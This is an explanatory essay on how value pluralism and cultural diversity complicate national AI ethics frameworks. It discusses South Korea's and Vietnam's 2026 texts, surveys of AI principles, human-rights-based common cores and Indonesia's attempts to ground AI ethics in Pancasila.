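# Value pluralism and the design of national AI ethics frameworks

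## What a national AI ethics framework is and why diversity makes it hard to write

A national AI ethics framework is a document, binding or not, in which a government states or endorses the values or principles that AI in its country should respect. Many governments have published one. They write for citizens who often differ in religion, culture and language, and there is no settled view on how a single national text should handle those differences.

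### What the documents contain and who writes them

Most frameworks are short. South Korea's, which the government announced on 24 August 2026, is typical. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles under them: human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Some of the guidance is specific enough to act on. For instance, developers should process personal information only for specified purposes and should let a human intervene when necessary. The fairness principle is much less specific, at least in Lee's summary. It calls for standards for fair treatment and inclusion, which mostly restates the principle.

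A framework differs from a statute chiefly in the consequences of ignoring it. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, says that South Korea's principles would be good to follow but carry no sanctions. Vietnam has both kinds of text. Its AI statute, which took effect on 1 March 2026, provides for administrative sanctions, criminal liability and compensation for violations (English text in Việt Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence*). It also instructs the Minister of Science and Technology to issue a separate ethics framework, which the state only "encourages" organizations and individuals to apply.

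A framework can be binding on some people and voluntary for others, though. The Vietnamese ministry issued its framework on 10 March 2026, and according to the legal publisher Conventus Law it applies directly to anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI for public administration or public services. Everyone else, such as a private chatbot company in Hanoi, is encouraged to follow it but doesn't have to.

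A technical standard also differs from a framework because an engineer can test a product against it. For example, a standard might turn a framework's call for "fairness" into a limit on how much a system's error rates may differ between groups of applicants. Frameworks still inform standards. Vietnam's law makes the framework a guiding basis for standards and technical regulations, and South Korea's ministry intends its principles to be a foundation for guidelines in each sector.

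A framework probably has most of its influence through this indirect route, since its direct effect on engineers looks small. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) finds that early guidelines had limited effect on how people develop software. An industry official similarly complained to Lee that the Korean principles contain what AI companies "obviously need to do anyway".

An expert group usually drafts the framework, which is revised after a consultation and then published. The European Union's 2019 guidelines followed this pattern, although they are not national. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a High-Level Expert Group proposed the guidelines, took comments from institutions and the public through an online platform, the AI Alliance, and revised the text in response. Most of the process, apart from the group's meetings, was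 not public.

South Korea's process was more open, and it was quick. The science ministry released a first draft in May 2026, received 116 written comments, and in response added accountability as a separate principle (최, 2026, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*). At a public debate on the second draft on 14 August, the ministry's head of AI policy said that a process with wide participation mattered more than the contents. Ten days later the ministry announced that a meeting of ministers had adopted the final text (정, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*).

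Northern Ireland's draft AI strategy, a broader kind of document, went through the stages in the same order. Government, industry and academia developed the draft, and an eight-week public consultation followed, according to 4ni's *Executive Office Opens Consultation On Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). This order means that most citizens first see a text after someone else has chosen the headings, although commenters can add one, as the Koreans did.

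### Pluralism, diversity and relativism

The claim that these lists are hard to write "because values are plural" can mean at least two things, which call for different remedies.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that they cannot all be reduced to one. Its best-known defender is Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas. Berlin contrasted it with what he called monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarizes in three claims: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together into a single whole. Berlin rejected all three, the last with particular force. He thought liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when everyone understands both values correctly. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*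 (1958), he described human goals as "in perpetual rivalry with one another". He also thought that values can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for comparing them and no general rule that always ranks one above the others.

Value diversity is the social fact that people and groups in a country hold different values or rank the same values differently. A country can have the conflicts that Berlin described without this diversity. If every citizen of South Korea endorsed all seven principles equally strongly, transparency would still conflict with privacy whenever fully explaining one person's result meant disclosing facts about someone else. Every citizen would feel that conflict, and they would still have to choose. Berlin observed in an address, printed in The New York Review of Books in March 1988, that values may clash "within the breast of a single individual".

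Berlin wrote in the same address that where everyone accepts the same goals, the only problems left are problems of means, which technology can solve. He meant this as a warning about utopias. It seems to conflict with the rest of his view, but the two are consistent if "accepting the same goals" means agreeing on their complete ordering, including how much privacy to give up for how much openness. Agreeing on a list of seven values falls far short of that. On Berlin's account, even people with identical orderings would lose something real each time they chose.

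People in a diverse society can still share some values. Berlin warned against dramatizing the conflict, because he saw "a great deal of broad agreement" about right and wrong across societies and over long stretches of time. Diversity also does not show that pluralism is true. If monism were correct, a country's citizens could still disagree widely, and some of them would be mistaken.

A long list of principles does not settle the philosophical question either. Harris and Dubljević (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a shift in AI ethics from single-principle theories to pluralist ones, and they count UNESCO's principles among the pluralist schemes for governing AI. That description of the lists is reasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism about foundations from the much weaker view that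 several values figure in everyday choices, perhaps all contributing to one deeper value. Almost everyone accepts the weaker view. A utilitarian who thinks that only well-being ultimately matters could consistently endorse the Korean list, on the ground that privacy and accountability tend to make lives go better.

People often confuse relativism with pluralism. Berlin illustrated relativism with a difference in taste, where one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is no more to be said. He thought moral differences were unlike this because people can imagine how someone might live by values remote from their own, and can still criticize those values.

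Critics have long doubted that this separates the two views, and Berlin's version of the contrast is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who regards a preference for black coffee as mere taste can understand it perfectly well. A clearer way to separate the views is to ask whether any values hold for everyone. Berlin thought some do. He allowed no compromise over slavery or over torture for pleasure or profit, whatever a culture might accept.

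A strict relativist drafting a framework can report what each community believes but has no grounds for telling any of them that a practice is unacceptable. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), a study of the values in the outputs of the language model GPT-3, rejects relativism partly because it gets in the way of any ethical standard that could guide developers. A pluralist can set minimum standards and still accept that there may be more than one defensible way to arrange things beyond them.

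### One sentence about school places

Suppose a country has two religious communities and three languages. Its education ministry uses an AI system to allocate school places, and the national framework needs a single sentence on fairness to cover it. The drafters begin with "The system shall treat every child fairly." Nobody objects, and nobody learns anything about what the system should do. (Real texts are often no more specific. The fairness clause in Vietnam's statute speaks of "guaranteeing fairness, transparency and non-discrimination" and moves on.)

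So the drafters try to spell out what fairness includes, but diversity makes it hard to choose which values to list. They can easily include equal chances for every child. The smaller religious community also wants the sentence to mention a child's upbringing in the family's faith, because it founded some of the schools for that purpose. Many in the larger community think a public computer system should ignore religion. Speakers of the smallest language care more about lessons their children can follow than about either point. An engineer who builds the system from the finished sentence will leave out any value it doesn't mention.

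Even if everyone agreed on which values to include, they would still have to decide which take priority. Suppose everyone now accepts both equal chances and religious upbringing. A school has 100 places and 200 applicants. Of the applicants, 120 are children from the larger community and 80 are from the smaller one, whose faith the school teaches. Here is what three possible admission rules would do, on average.

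| Rule | Places for the larger community (120 applicants) | Places for the smaller community (80 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Children of the school's faith first | 20 | 80 |
| Half the places reserved for the school's faith, then a lottery among everyone left | 40 | 60 |

Under the lottery every child has one chance in two. If children of the faith come first, a child from the larger community has one chance in six. The ministry could defend any of the three rules by appeal to the same two values, but 40 places depend on which rule it picks. The compromise in the bottom row fits Berlin's advice to balance claims, so much of one value and so much of another. The figure of one half does not follow from the list of values, and Berlin would not have expected it to. He thought that "the concrete situation is almost everything", which gives a drafter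 some reason not to fix a ranking in advance for every school in the country. The drawback is that whoever configures the system will then do the ranking, probably without announcing it.

Translation adds another difficulty, because the ministry has to publish the sentence in three languages. The nearest word to "fair" in the language of the capital might suggest one rule for all, without favorites, while the northern word suggests equal shares between groups and the word on the coast suggests giving most to those who need most. Readers of the three versions would then disagree about a lottery for school places, even though all of them had endorsed the sentence. The reader in the capital would be satisfied with the lottery. The northern reader would expect each community to get its share of the places, whatever the draw produced, and the reader on the coast would ask why a child with no other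 school within reach had to draw lots at all.

These languages are invented, but the difficulty is familiar. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Australian phrase "tall poppies", which describes people who have risen too far above the rest and whom others would like to cut down to size. A translator can get both words right and still lose the attitude to equality that the phrase expresses. The ministry could settle the legal question by declaring one version authoritative, but it would then be adopting one language group's idea of fairness for everybody.

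Diversity causes only part of this trouble. Even with one religion and one language, the school would have twice as many applicants as places, and parents who agreed about everything would still have to weigh a short walk to school against keeping siblings together or helping the poorest child. But in a diverse country the disappointed families may share a faith or a language, instead of being scattered and having little in common, and they may notice that the people who wrote the sentence don't share it.

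There are five main positions on what the drafters should do. Some would have them start from a core of principles, based on human rights, that is the same for every community and country. Others would build on the nation's founding values, as written down in a state philosophy such as Indonesia's Pancasila or Malaysia's Rukun Negara. Followers of the American philosopher John Rawls, who considered lasting disagreement about religion and morality normal in a free society, look for principles that each community can accept for its own reasons. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, among others, want the framework to give communities their own standing and authority over matters that concern them. Agonists, who agree with the political theorist Chantal Mouffe that every consensus excludes someone, would keep the disagreement open.

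## The case for one common core of principles based on human rights

Defenders of a common core think that people in a diverse country already agree on the principles that matter most for AI. In their view, these principles are human rights or follow from them, so the framework should state them in the same words for everybody and leave citizens to disagree about God, family life and the good society.

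A common core based on human rights suits a diverse country. A small religious or linguistic community has reason to fear that a larger one will write the list of values. Human rights belong to each person whatever the majority thinks, so a member of the small community can cite them when she challenges the people who wrote the framework. She would have much less to appeal to if the list came from the majority's traditions.

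If the agreement exists, it should appear in the documents that governments and others have written, and several researchers have looked for it there.

### What the counts found

The counts that people usually cite are several years old. In the best known, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them published after 2016. They coded the ethical terms in each document and grouped the terms under eleven principles.

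| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | security, safety, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
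| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around those five. They also found substantial disagreement about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. Under transparency, for example, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of the data used, the system's limitations or the money invested in it.

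Some of the convergence comes from the grouping itself. A document that promised only accessibility and one that promised only a right to redress would both count toward justice and fairness. It is useful to know that 68 documents mention something from that group, but this does not show that 68 organizations want the same thing.

The count also consists mostly of documents from outside government. Government agencies issued 18 of them, private companies issued 19, and universities, professional bodies and others issued the rest.

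The principles near the top of the table are not obviously human rights. Many writers treat dignity as the foundation of human rights, yet it appears in just 13 documents, while transparency and accountability could just as easily be principles of good engineering. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) offers a more generous reading of the same figures, pointing out that privacy and non-maleficence both fall within human rights, whatever the documents call them. That seems right for those two, but it is harder to say the same of transparency, the most common principle.

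Two later reviews produced similar lists of principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, and about two thirds referred to human rights. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles.

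More recently, Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examined a database of more than 100 frameworks from governments, companies and international organizations, including Chinese and Japanese ones. By interpreting the database's keywords, he found ten shared themes, including fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and human dignity. He does not report how many documents contain each theme, so readers cannot use the study to check whether agreement has grown since 2019. Still, the vocabulary has lasted, and the five most frequent principles in the 2019 count all reappear, in slightly different words, among the seven that South Korea adopted in August 2026.

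### From shared words to human rights

Even if the count were perfect, a citizen who rejects a principle would have no particular reason to accept it just because 73 documents contain it. Defenders of the common core therefore add an argument about what people with different moral beliefs could fairly ask of each other.

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, set the argument out, building on a paper of 2020 by one of them, the philosopher Iason Gabriel. It goes roughly like this:

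1. Anyone who tries to build an ethical AI system has to put some values into it.
2. People's moral beliefs vary widely. A designer who picks a favorite theory, or who never considers the question, risks imposing values on people who reject them.
3. So designers need a fair way of choosing values. A promising one is to look for an "overlapping consensus", meaning principles that people can accept from within different moral outlooks.
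4. Human rights are a particularly good candidate for such a consensus.
5. AI systems should therefore respect human rights, and people should deploy them in ways that strengthen human rights in practice.

Most of the controversy is about the fourth step. Prabhakaran and colleagues support it partly with history. The committee that drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and a larger group of countries, many newly independent, influenced the two covenants that followed in 1966. They also cite scholarship that finds some support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and point to people who have claimed these rights, from Indigenous movements to the protesters of the Arab Spring.

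The last kind of evidence is probably the best. It is often possible to find support for an idea somewhere in a large tradition, and finding it doesn't show that most people in the tradition agree. Someone who goes out to protest for a right under a hostile government has shown that she wants it. (The government she is protesting against may be the one that writes the AI framework, of course.)

Prabhakaran and colleagues were writing about AI products that a few Western companies sell worldwide. Their argument for human rights also applies fairly well to a government writing for its own citizens, though the problem is different. If human rights can provide common ground between Confucian and Islamic thought across continents, they can presumably do the same for two communities in one country, who at least share courts and a parliament. Most governments have also ratified the international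 human rights covenants, so a framework that starts from human rights restates promises they have already made.

Rights also have an advantage over a bare list of values because they come with duties, whereas a value such as fairness doesn't specify who owes what to whom. Prabhakaran and colleagues explain that states carry the main duties under human rights law, that individuals must not violate rights, and that under United Nations principles of 2011 companies have to identify the risks their business poses to human rights and then prevent or reduce them. Drafters can use this division of duties instead of inventing their own.

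Prabhakaran and colleagues discuss four objections. Critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn complain that talk of rights neglects collective goods and the distribution of wealth, and others say it neglects animals and the rest of the non-human world. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede both points. They reply that human rights cover a set of especially important claims, and that respecting them is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

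The other two objections concern culture. Relativists say that one society may properly allow what another calls a violation. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which treats the Universal Declaration as a minimal response to values that people in most cultures share and to the threats that modern states and markets pose to human dignity everywhere. Others object that human rights are a tool of Western power. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that Western governments have sometimes used them that way, but anti-colonial movements and opponents of dictators have used them too.

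These replies are good, but they make the core smaller. If human rights are a minimal baseline on which each society can build, then most of what citizens of a diverse country argue about lies above it. The claim that diversity needs no special treatment would then be true only of the baseline.

Bajgar and Horenovsky accept a small core and present its size as an advantage. They would have AI systems respect negative rights, which protect a person from outside interference, starting with those that already have wide agreement, such as the right to life and the protection of property. They leave out positive rights, which entitle a person to receive something, because they think the state is the natural provider of those. Such a core leaves less to disagree about, and engineers may find it easier to build. However, it excludes education, which is their own example of a positive right. A ministry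 that uses AI to allocate school places would therefore find little guidance in it, even though that ministry owes children an education.

*A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021), a staff paper and not UN policy, arranges values in layers, which offers a way to keep the common core small while still including other values. At the bottom are core values that rest on human rights, such as dignity and autonomy. Above them come constitutional values such as the rule of law, then the beliefs and norms of particular groups, and then personal convictions. A national framework written this way could use the same bottom layer for everyone, but its drafters would still need to decide what happens when two groups in the third layer want different things from one public system.

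### What governments have agreed to

Governments have endorsed human rights as a basis for AI several times. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The first of its four values is respect for human rights and human dignity. Another is diversity and inclusiveness, so its drafters evidently thought that a common core did not fully address difference. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that stressed human rights in its design and use. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text.

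The most detailed endorsement came on 6 October 2026, when the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The resolution names privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and participation in public affairs among the rights at risk. It also affirms that international law applies to AI and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

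The Council adopted it without a vote. This is weak evidence of agreement, because it means only that no member insisted on voting. A state can allow a text to pass while rejecting parts of it. The Council adopted an earlier resolution on AI by consensus in 2023, but Morocco World News reported that China and India dissociated themselves from that consensus, and that China called some of the content "controversial" without giving details. In July 2025, the Council also adopted a broader text, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote.

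Drafters can also get consensus by saying little about the hard cases. In *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, civil society groups welcomed the October resolution's attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that it did not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or the effects of AI on freedom of assembly and association. Governments and their own minorities are especially likely to disagree about surveillance, so a core with little on the subject leaves out a protection that a small community might badly need.

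Agreement also seems harder to reach on who will be in charge. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The objections in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* were about procedure, whether the text favored particular technologies, and money for poorer countries to take part. None was about human rights. This fits the common-core view reasonably well, since states can share values and still disagree about institutions.

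The larger difficulty is that governments adopted all of these texts. A diplomat in Geneva speaks for a whole country, including communities that may have had no say in her instructions. A drafter can therefore learn something from consensus among states about what other governments will accept, but little about whether citizens at home agree.

### Who wrote the documents

Critics of the convergence claim often say that it reflects the views of a few rich countries, and this is true of the 2019 count. The United States supplied 20 of the 84 documents, EU institutions and member states 19, and the United Kingdom 14, together 63% of the total. India supplied one. No African or South American country issued any, except through international bodies. RealKM (2019), a knowledge-management magazine, noted that the search's language criteria may have favored documents in English, which may have made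 the imbalance worse.

Defenders can answer that the same principles appeared when other countries began to write their own. RealKM found that the Beijing AI Principles, which were published too late for the count, seemed consistent with all eleven. The October 2026 resolution is a better example because the countries behind it were not mainly rich and Western. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, credits Bangladesh and other states of the Global South with leading it, and reports that the text warns against leaving technical capacity in the hands of a few. A press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, reported in Bengali by bdnews24.com (2026), lists the core group as Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal.

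So the objection is strong against the old counts and much weaker against the current position, but part of it still holds. Many frameworks refer to or echo one another, which Younas takes as a sign of dialogue between cultures, but it could equally be a sign of copying. If a ministry with six months and a small staff starts from the European guidelines and changes a few headings, its document adds one to the count without adding an independent judgment. A hundred documents that borrow from the same three or four sources are much weaker evidence of a common core than a hundred written separately, and we cannot tell from any of these reviews which situation we have.

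### One right, several readings

People who endorse the same right may also understand it differently. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed this in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). Wong took seriously the danger that bad actors will use culture as an excuse, for instance by saying that privacy isn't a value in their country or that their people prefer a strong state. But Wong also thought that advocates of a human rights approach to AI had largely neglected cultural difference, which human rights theorists have long discussed. Wong concluded that the approach needs an account of cultural values to work.

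Younas gives examples of how far apart the readings can be. A person may arrive at fairness through equal rights, the Confucian ideal of social harmony or divine justice in Islamic law. This may not matter if everyone wants the same thing from an AI system, but sometimes they don't. Suppose a hospital's AI system detects a serious cancer. In one community, patients think privacy means that the patient hears first and alone. In another, people think the news belongs to the family, who should decide how to break it. Both communities would vote for a framework that protects privacy, but the hospital would still have to decide whom the system should notify.

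A defender of the core can reply that the two readings overlap a great deal. Neither community wants the hospital to sell the diagnosis to the patient's employer, and a framework that prevents this is valuable. The core can also protect people from their own government's account of their culture. When officials announce that "our people" care little about privacy, they may be overruling a minority that cares about it very much. Wong's worry about excuses is, if anything, more pressing within a diverse country than between countries.

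Where readings of human rights differ, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that an adjudicator should decide. On their account, an AI system's behavior complies with human rights if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does. Courts already make such judgments about human rights in general. But a national ethics framework often has no court to rule on it, and even a strong court may decline to impose a single reading. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to apply rights in their own way, which tends to be wider on sensitive moral and religious questions. National authorities then have to choose a reading themselves, although the common core was supposed to settle that choice for them.

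### The same words in a different order

The hardest objection to answer is that frameworks can share the same principles but rank them differently. South Korea's seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and counting how many documents include each principle would show perfect agreement whichever rankings the documents used. None of the reviews measured how the documents rank their principles, and most frameworks don't rank them at all.

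Human rights work better here than a list of values because human rights law sets some priorities. The bans on torture and slavery have no exceptions, which matches Berlin's refusal to compromise over them. Governments may limit many other rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, but only by law, for a legitimate purpose and no more than necessary. Scanning every citizen's messages to catch a few tax cheats would fail that test under almost any ranking of values that people hold.

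The test helps less when both sides have a serious claim. In the example of the school with 100 places, the Universal Declaration supports the parents who want equal treatment regardless of religion, because it bans discrimination. It also supports the families who want a school of their own faith, because it gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive. Both communities can therefore honestly cite the same document. Human rights could rule out a system that rejected children because of the language they speak at home, but it would be much harder to show that they require 40 places for the smaller community and not 60 or 80.

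## Building the framework on the nation's own founding values

Some drafters would look for common ground in the nation's founding values rather than in human rights. Many diverse countries have a short text, or at least a well-known set of ideas, that an earlier generation adopted to hold different groups together. Indonesia has Pancasila, five principles from 1945, and Malaysia has Rukun Negara, five from 1970. India has its constitution. South Africa has Ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity that the negotiators who ended apartheid wrote into the interim constitution of 1993. On this view, a government should derive its values for AI from these founding values instead of starting with a list from Brussels or Paris.

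### An agreement the country has already made

Defenders of this approach think the hardest negotiation over a nation's values took place at its founding. Indonesia is their best example. In 1945 the politicians preparing for independence had to decide what place Islam would have in a country with a large Muslim majority and many other faiths. A draft preamble to the constitution obliged Muslims to follow Islamic law. On 18 August, the day after the declaration of independence, the leaders removed that clause because they had heard that Christians in the east might refuse to join the new state. They kept five principles, the first of which names no religion: belief in one God, a just and civilized humanity, the unity of Indonesia, democracy guided by wise deliberation among representatives, and social justice for all Indonesians.

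The argument from this history is that the country's groups have already found values they can live under together, at a time when failure could have split the country. A ministry with a small staff and a deadline is unlikely to do better. Judges, teachers and officials have also had decades to work out what the founding text means, far longer than anyone has had with a list of AI principles written last year.

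People can also invoke founding values more easily because they already know them. Indonesian schoolchildren recite Pancasila at flag ceremonies, but very few people anywhere know UNESCO's principles by heart. If a farmer complains that a benefits system violates the government's own promise in Pancasila of "social justice for all Indonesians", officials can hardly dismiss the complaint as foreign, as they sometimes do with complaints about human rights.

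Founding texts also contain values that international lists tend to neglect. Solidarity, for instance, came last in the count by Jobin and colleagues. Unity, deliberation and duties to one's neighbors are central to several founding texts, and a framework that started from the common core might leave them out.

Some people outside government also want local foundations. The digital rights group EngageMedia (2025) published a civil society paper on Indonesian AI policy with a chapter on "decolonizing" AI ethics by building general principles from a local perspective.

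These are good reasons to consult the founding text, but it is less clear that AI principles can be derived from such a text. The leaders of 1945 settled a question about religion and the state, and they had no reason to consider how often a fraud-detection system should be allowed to flag the wrong person.

### Deleting the founding value

We can test how much a founding value contributes to a framework by removing the value and any duty that the drafters would have had no other reason to include. We then check whether any developer, company or ministry would have to do something different.

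A framework can cite a founding value without that value affecting the duties it imposes. If it says "In the spirit of national unity, developers shall protect personal data," a drafter can delete the opening phrase without changing the developers' duty. National unity makes a large difference to the duty in "Because we are one nation with many languages, any public service that uses AI shall answer citizens in their own." Without that value, a ministry that wanted to save money would probably offer only the national language.

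A value that fails this test may still be worth having. People may accept a rule more readily when it is written in words they learned at school, which the test does not measure. A value can also affect how officials interpret a vague duty, even if it adds nothing to the list. But a government that says it *derived* its AI principles from a founding text is making a stronger claim, which it is fair to test by deleting the text.

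### Pancasila in Indonesia

Indonesia has tried harder than most countries to connect AI ethics to its founding values, the five principles of Pancasila. In March 2023, Gadjah Mada University (UGM) in Yogyakarta and UNESCO launched recommendations on AI ethics that grew out of research on Pancasila. According to the UGM Faculty of Philosophy (2023), a UNESCO specialist said that a national research project had combined the worldview of Pancasila with UNESCO's recommendations. The faculty's dean, Siti Murtiningsih, said that people still regard the five values as abstract and universal, so someone has to translate them into clear and concrete rules.

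She suggested starting with how AI ethics works in areas such as transparency, capability, sustainability, adaptation, resilience, credibility, public space and democracy. Democracy is one of the five principles, and public space is at least close to it. The others would fit well in a framework for Norway.

At an event on teaching AI ethics in August of that year, an officer from UNESCO's Jakarta office said that the values in UNESCO's Recommendation "strongly resonate" with Pancasila (UGM Faculty of Philosophy, 2023). This is probably true, and it reassures anyone who worries that local values will undermine human rights. However, if the two sets of values agree closely, it matters less which one a drafter starts from.

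The example below proposes one duty for each principle of Pancasila, to test whether Pancasila could produce duties that a standard list doesn't. The duties are illustrations, and an Indonesian drafter might well choose others.

| Principle | A duty it could support | Would a standard list already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in one God | A public chatbot must not issue religious rulings as if it were a cleric | No |
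| Just and civilized humanity | A person, and not a system, decides whether to cut off someone's benefits | Yes, as human oversight |
| Unity of Indonesia | Public services that use AI must work in regional languages | Partly, as inclusiveness |
| Democracy through deliberation | A ministry must meet the people a system will affect, and answer their objections, before it deploys the system | Rarely |
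| Social justice | A data center may not take water while nearby households go short | Partly, as sustainability |

The last row describes a real dispute. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026), a set of proposals from Indonesian civil society groups, describes water shortages reported by residents of the island of Batam, where developers are building 18 data centers in an industrial complex. In 2024, homes had water for only a few hours a day, while the complex had it without interruption. Once ten of the centers are fully running in 2032, they may use 8% of the present water supply. A duty about water based on social justice would matter a great deal to people in Batam.

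So Pancasila could pass the test. Whether it does depends on what the government has written, which so far is a circular and a draft regulation.

Indonesia's communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, signed the circular on AI ethics on 19 December 2023. Kontan's *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (2023) quotes him as saying that it was for businesses that do AI programming and for public and private operators of electronic systems. The circular lists nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reprints the values and their accompanying duties, none of which mentions Pancasila, Indonesia's founding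 principles.

There are echoes, though. The Indonesian word for the second value, *kemanusiaan*, is also the first word of Pancasila's second principle. Under that heading the circular asks operators to protect human rights, social relationships, and each person's beliefs and opinions. It also has one demanding duty, which is to ensure that AI does not set policy or make decisions on matters that concern humanity. A defender could reasonably trace this to "just and civilized humanity". But a drafter who had only read the European guidelines would also have had a reason to write it, since human oversight is a standard principle. (Intellectual property has the opposite problem. It takes some ingenuity to get it out of any of the five principles.)

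The circular has little force in any case. Nandini's *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, written for the ministry's legal bureau, explains that the circular contains no sanctions and falls outside the official hierarchy of legislation. The ministry chose a circular because it could fill a legal gap quickly while officials prepared something stronger.

The stronger document, a presidential regulation on AI ethics, does mention Pancasila. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, two lawyers who have summarized the draft, call Pancasila its "primary moral foundation" and locate it in the preamble. The duties come later and resemble those in many other countries. Ministries and companies have to sort AI uses into unacceptable, high and low risk, reduce the risks they find, and set up a way for users to report incidents. Companies also have to assess their own systems using questionnaires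 about bias, transparency and privacy, and send the results to the relevant ministry.

Deleting Pancasila from the preamble would not change the questionnaire that a bank in Surabaya fills in. Fitrianggraeni and Putri also write that ministries should integrate social justice and national unity "into AI algorithms". That would make a real difference, but no one knows how to do it. They cite a journal article on metaethics for that sentence, not the draft.

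Other evidence supports this. Nandini gives the ministry's reasons for the regulation as safety, security and the lack of any systematic national guideline, and doesn't mention Pancasila. The draft rules that Ramzy M. quotes also leave Pancasila out of their definition of AI ethics, which is a set of moral principles for making AI responsible, fair, transparent, respectful of privacy, secure, open to human oversight and lawful.

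Ramzy M. and the other civil society groups want much more specific duties. They would give people a right to have a human review certain decisions and to receive a written answer within 14 days, and they would require operators to keep records for at least five years. They present these proposals as a continuation of civil society's 2025 position paper, but for legal support they cite European law on data protection, AI and platform work, South Korea's AI statute and existing Indonesian regulations. These campaigners wanted principles from a local perspective, but when they had to write an enforceable article, they mostly looked for good models in existing law. That was sensible, but it suggests that detailed duties don't usually come from founding values.

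A defender could reasonably reply that Indonesian law already treats Pancasila as the source of all state law, so every regulation is supposed to conform to it whether or not the text mentions it. On this account, it is a mistake to look for Pancasila in particular articles. This may be right as a matter of law, but it also means that naming Pancasila in an AI regulation adds nothing to the regulation, and that the drafters could have written the same duties without having Pancasila in mind.

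Some people see the resemblance to other countries as an advantage. In Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026), Heru Sutadi, who directs a technology institute, says that Indonesia's direction is "well aligned" with the rest of the world on risk, ethics, transparency, accountability and human oversight. He expects this to help Indonesian AI products win acceptance abroad. Exporters have good reason to want principles that foreign customers recognize, so a government has some reason to keep the distinctive part of its framework small.

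### How Indonesia wrote its draft

The consultation was large and quick. VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* reports that on 7 August 2025, with the drafts complete and the public consultation yet to start, deputy communications minister Nezar Patria said officials had held about 21 meetings in almost six weeks. These involved seven working groups from ministries and other institutions, and sometimes 300 to 350 people joined a single discussion. The public consultation opened the next day and was due to close on 22 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs opened consultation on AI ethics guidelines*. Pancasila's fourth principle calls for deliberation, and two weeks for public comment seems short for a country of more than 280 million people.

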